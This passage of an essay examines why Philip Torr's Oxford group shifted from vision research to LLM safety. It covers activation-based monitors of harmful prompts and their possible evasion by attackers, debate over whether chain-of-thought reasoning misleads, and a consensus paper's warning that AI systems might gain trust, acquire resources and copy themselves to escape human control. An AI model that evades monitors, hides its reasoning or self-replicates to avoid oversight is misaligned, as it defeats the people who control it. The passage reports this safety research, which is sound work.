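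Later research has weakened one of these caveats by showing that the parameters need not be hand-picked. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a single attention layer with random parameters can approximate a broad class of functions, given suitable prompt vectors, although these must still be long, large or numerous enough. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treated a trained model as a statistical predictor and also found limits on prompting, some of which could be overcome only by changing the model's parameters.

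The 2023 explanation for why prefix-tuning often does poorly has also been disputed. In experiments for *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), longer prefixes moved a model further from its original attention pattern, and the paper attributes the weak performance to something other than fixed attention. The equation for a single layer still holds, but the limit it describes may not be the main reason prefixes do poorly in large models.

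It is still an open question which of the two papers better describes the LLMs people use. This matters for safety because if a prompt could draw any behaviour from a real model, no amount of safety training would be enough. Neither paper took much from vision. Their mathematics comes from work on attention and from approximation theory, the study of how well simple functions can imitate complicated ones.

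### Monitoring a model from the inside

If developers can't rely on training to remove an LLM's harmful skills, they can still monitor for their use. A second LLM could check every request, but that takes a lot of compute. A linear probe takes much less. As an LLM processes a prompt, it produces thousands of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total marks the prompt as harmful.

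Some patterns are beyond a weighted sum. Imagine two activations that signal harm when both are positive or both are negative, and safety when their signs differ. No choice of weights on the two separates the cases, but their product does, because it is positive exactly when the signs match. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a monitor that starts with a linear probe and adds products of two activations, then of three, and so on:

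score = w₀ + Σ wₐzₐ + Σ wₐᵦzₐzᵦ + …

The z's are activations and the w's are learned weights. A model with 5,000 activations has 25 million pairs of activations, so the researchers used a compressed form of the weights. They trained the monitor one stage at a time, freezing the earlier stages, so that it works as a classifier at whichever stage the calculation stops. A developer can run more stages on every prompt, or stop after the linear probe when a case is clear and calculate the products only for doubtful prompts.

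The researchers tested the monitor on four LLMs with up to 30 billion parameters, using WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to deceive. The monitor matched or beat small neural networks of the same size. At best, on certain models and kinds of harmful prompt, its accuracy was 10% better than a linear probe's and 6% better than a neural network's, but the typical gain was smaller. Stopping the calculation early on easy prompts gave about the same performance as the full calculation and used little more computation than a linear probe. Researchers can also trace the monitor's decisions to particular combinations of activations, which is hard with a neural network. Unlike VALID, the monitor comes with no guarantee, and an attacker might find prompts that it misses.

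Oldfield and colleagues credit the early exit partly to a 2001 paper on face detection by Sami Romdhani, Torr and others, written before the group existed. The paper's detector used a quick test to rule out most parts of an image, and examined more closely only the parts that might contain a face. But the aim of reading harmful intent from an LLM's activations comes from interpretability, which reached the group mainly through Barez.

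An easier way to find out what a model is doing would be to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued that this text can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. Bibi was a co-author, but Torr was not. Zaman and Srivastava replied in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a common test counts incomplete explanations as false, and that in some models more than half of the chains it flags pass on other measures.

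### Old questions and new methods

None of these papers uses randomised smoothing or branch and bound, the group's two main approaches to certifying image models. The group still aimed to certify models, but it used new mathematics to suit text. The attacks on VLMs are the closest continuation of the earlier work, because both the question and the medium are the same.

Latent Guard is a borderline case because it filters text but was made by people who mostly worked on images. The theory of prompting was new to the group, and so was interpretability of LLMs, although the monitor borrows from face detection. Testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works was probably the best habit the group could have brought from its vision research, but it carried over unevenly. VALID's bound holds for every prompt by construction, while some of the attacks used to test Latent Guard were aimed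 at a different part of the system.

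## Why did the group move, by its own account and on other evidence?

The Torr Vision Group explains briefly on its home page that it "has branched out to other areas" because many deep learning techniques developed for computer vision apply more broadly. It says it is also interested in safety because many of its advances were moving from theory into real use. Torr doesn't seem to have published a fuller account of the decision, though he may have discussed it in interviews.

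The home page is undated, and its newest news items are from August 2026. It gives AI agents a lot of space, which suggests that the group wrote the passage after most of the change had happened. The passage may therefore make the decision look tidier than it was.

The point about real use fits the group's older work better than its newer work. Companies were already selling products based on its vision research in the Brookes years. Torr has since founded or advised several more, including the self-driving company FiveAI and the identity-checking company Onfido, according to *Philip Torr*, a profile by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. People in that position have good reason to worry about someone fooling a camera, and Arnab and colleagues were testing for this in 2017. But in 2023 the group began to study LLMs that OpenAI, Meta and other companies had built and released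 to the public, rather than systems based on its own research.

### Safety in concrete cases

The group divides its safety work into two tasks, the first of which concerns models that generate text or images. Members try to prevent harmful output, stop attackers from hijacking a model, and develop certification methods that guarantee against unsafe behaviour. They are applying this work in a project with the BBC on misinformation, building tools to detect deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), find factual errors in news and explain how the tools reached their results.

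The second task concerns AI agents, including several agents working together. The group wants to extend its methods for generative models to these systems.

The group also claims to be well placed for this work, because safety is "easier to reason about when grounded in concrete use cases" and its members have experience of developing such uses. The claim has some merit, since the BBC can test how often a tool labels a genuine photograph as fake, but nobody can test whether a model is "safe" in general. The certificate that Emde and colleagues developed also depends on a concrete use, because someone must decide which subjects a chatbot may discuss.

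The weakness is that some risks aren't specific to one use. A company can sell the same LLM as a tutor, a programmer and a customer-service agent, and a dangerous ability may show up in a setting nobody thought to test. Torr has put his name to warnings about such risks, but the group's own description of its safety work leaves them out.

### What Torr has said about risk

In 2023 Torr signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He was therefore willing to be publicly associated with that concern, but hundreds of people signed, and signing doesn't show how much the concern affected anyone's research.

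Torr contributed that year to the Alan Turing Institute's evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, which was mostly about nearer-term problems. The Institute (2023) warned that criminals could use LLMs for fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation, and that careless users could spread false information or leak private data. It also discussed bias, environmental harm and the effects on workers. It proposed audits, incident reporting and monitoring of models after release, among other measures. These concerns and proposals are close to what the group means by AI safety.

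The response combines the views of many researchers at the institute, so it is weak evidence of what Torr himself believed. The witness list in the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) includes the institute but does not list Torr or his group separately. The response does show that Torr was involved in LLM policy before most of the group's safety papers came out, since the call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

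When the group announced the evidence, it also linked to "the consensus paper". This was probably an early version (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Torr co-authored and *Science* published on 20 May 2024. The paper warned that AI systems might gain people's trust, acquire resources and copy themselves to other computers to avoid human control. The worst outcomes it described were large-scale loss of life and human extinction. It called for governments to require developers to show that their systems were safe, and to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable ones.

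Torr's own comments had a different emphasis. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the press release for the paper, he said he believed the benefits of AI would outweigh the downsides "if we tread carefully". He thought one of the biggest immediate risks was that governments and companies would use rapid data processing to "control society", and he feared an "Orwellian future" under a totalitarian state. Guardrails and protection against hijacking would do little to help in that scenario, because the danger would come from the AI's owners and the AI could work exactly as they intended.

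The same release groups some of the co-authors by field and lists Torr under computer vision, separately from the safety researchers. The university apparently still regarded him as a vision scientist in May 2024.

Torr also belongs to the *AI Existential Safety Community*, a network of researchers who want AI to remain safe even if it surpasses people at almost every task. The network is run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. His membership is ambiguous evidence of his motives, because the institute invites professors to join if they are interested in "free funding" for students and postdocs working on AI existential safety.

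The researchers who brought much of the new work to Oxford were more explicit. In a profile for the same institute, Gu writes that responsible development of AI is crucial for "safeguarding humanity's future". He was answering a question about why he cares about existential safety, so he had an obvious reason to stress it. His example of relevant research, making image generators behave responsibly, is a much smaller problem. Barez had stronger ties to existential safety, and by December 2023 he was affiliated with both the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

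### The safety grants came later

If money drew the group into LLM safety, grants for that subject should have arrived before the papers or at about the same time. The ones with public details came afterwards. Bibi leads Oxford's part in all three:

| Award | Date | Amount for Oxford | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute seed grant | 2025 | Up to £200,000 | Testing and certifying agents that operate a computer |
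| KAUST Competitive Research Grant | Undated, probably 2025 or 2026 | Not given | Safety and reliability of AI agents, over 36 months |
| Horizon Europe award for GENESIS-AI | Undated, probably 2025 or 2026 | €582,000 | Using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, over three years |

The first of these came from a British government body called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025. Bibi works on the project with Torr and Adam Mahdi of the Oxford Internet Institute. The scheme offered each of its 20 projects at most £200,000, so the actual award may have been smaller. Bibi justifies the project in the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* by pointing out that many companies already use agents to do things like send emails and make bank transactions. This is a better argument from real use than the home page's,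 because it doesn't depend on the group having invented the technology.

The KAUST grant is a collaboration with Bernard Ghanem, in whose lab Bibi worked before Oxford, so a personal connection may matter as well as the subject. It funds Bibi's research and one postdoc. GENESIS-AI has 18 partners, including Siemens, Airbus and Bosch. The University of Oxford says the project will build AI that improves itself and responds to cyberattacks. Much of that is using AI for security rather than making the AI itself safe.

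KAUST also funded a one-year postdoc position in the group, which the University of Oxford advertised with an application deadline of 10 July 2026. The researcher would study LLM agents that can change a computer's settings and use online services. The work would include attacking these agents in experiments, looking for ways to hijack them, and developing safeguards and certification.

These awards can't have caused papers that members had already written. But researchers anticipate where money will go, so the prospect of grants could have influenced them in 2023. There is no direct evidence of that, and the group already had the Turing AI fellowship, which could have helped pay for a move into LLMs without requiring one. The later grants better explain why the work has continued and why so much of it is now about agents.

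Commercial interests may also have encouraged the group to study agents. Schmidt Sciences lists Eigent and CamelAI, which both develop systems of cooperating AI agents, among the ventures that Torr has founded or advised. Someone involved in building agents has reason to want them both secure and widely used.

### Building autonomous scientists

The group's other main aim is to build "AI Scientists" that would form hypotheses, design and run experiments, analyse the results and revise their theories "with minimal human supervision". The group wants to use them to find drugs and materials. It also wants to build a general-purpose version that could learn the literature and methods of any field. It reports that recent prototypes have discovered new algorithms and mathematical conjectures.

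Torr's most prominent recent award is for this side of the work. In November 2025 Schmidt Sciences gave him a senior fellowship in its AI2050 programme to develop an AI historian. The system is meant to interpret texts, maps, images and archaeological data, fill gaps in the records and test competing explanations of why societies last or change. One question it is meant to address is what makes societies more cohesive. The group launched a version, Chronos, in July 2026.

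Torr hopes to found a discipline of "computational historiography" in which people and AI work together. Balliol College's *Old Member awarded prestigious AI2050 Senior Fellowship* (2025) quotes him as calling this "my dream project". He may have other ambitions too, but the phrase makes it harder to argue that concern about risk was the main motive for his research by 2025.

A more serious objection is that AI Scientists would make AI more capable and autonomous while researchers are still working out how to control it. Two of Torr's co-authors on the *Science* paper raised versions of this worry in the press release. Stuart Russell called it "utterly reckless" to increase the capabilities of advanced systems before anyone understands how to make them safe. Jeff Clune warned that AI was already speeding up AI development and might lead to systems that rapidly improve themselves. An AI Scientist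 able to work in any field could presumably contribute to this by doing machine learning research.

The group doesn't answer this objection directly, but one could build a reply from its home page. The group plans to give the drug-discovery system certified constraints so that it avoids toxic compounds. Its argument about concrete cases also implies that people who build autonomous systems will understand the systems' faults better than people who only study them from outside. And if companies are going to deploy agents anyway, researchers need realistic ones to test. Torr's remark about treading carefully fits this view, since he wanted AI's benefits as well as protection from its dangers.

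This reply works well for some of the projects. An AI historian that helps scholars search archives seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and a safety researcher could learn something from its mistakes. The reply works less well for the general-purpose AI scientist. Restricting which molecules a system proposes doesn't limit what else it can do, and the group doesn't say how it would decide that such a scientist was too capable to release. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be able to restrict the autonomy of exceptionally capable systems in important social roles, while the group presents minimal supervision as a goal.

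The "AI Social Scientist" is the hardest project to reconcile with Torr's views. It would form hypotheses about how people and institutions behave, design large online experiments and analyse data "at unprecedented scale". A government that wanted to control its population would find those abilities useful. The group promises to preserve privacy and ethical standards, and Torr plans to release the historian's software and data openly. Open release would let outsiders check the work, but also let the people Torr worries about use the same tools. So the project could contribute to the danger he described in 2024.

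### Concern, skills and the wider field

Changes in the wider field best explain when the group moved. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and set off what the Alan Turing Institute called "an explosion of interest" in LLMs. The group published its first papers on LLMs within about a year. A machine learning group that ignored LLMs in 2023 would have had trouble attracting students. Much of Torr's later work on reasoning and agents also has no particular connection to safety.

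Trends in the wider field don't easily explain why so much of the group's work was about safety. In its press release for the *Science* paper, the University of Oxford gives an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. In Torr's broader publication record for 2024, the share was about a fifth. The gap is wide, although the two figures may use different definitions of safety, and the second is larger because it counts robustness and security.

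The group's existing skills partly explain the move. Researchers who had spent years attacking and certifying image classifiers could ask similar questions about VLMs and LLMs, and Bibi's career closely follows this path. These skills also explain why the group works more on jailbreaks and hijacked agents than on the concentration of power that worried Torr. They don't explain the interpretability research, which Barez brought to the group and which drew little on computer vision.

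Concern about risk probably did contribute to the move, although it was stronger, or at least more explicit, in some members than in others. The recruitment of Gu and Barez is better evidence of this concern than Torr's signatures, because a research post costs money and could have gone to someone else. It is less clear whether Torr was looking for safety researchers in 2023, in which case he had already chosen the new direction, or was simply hiring good machine learning researchers, who may have brought it with them. By the summer of 2026 the choice was deliberate, since the group was advertising for someone to work on the safety of LLM agents.
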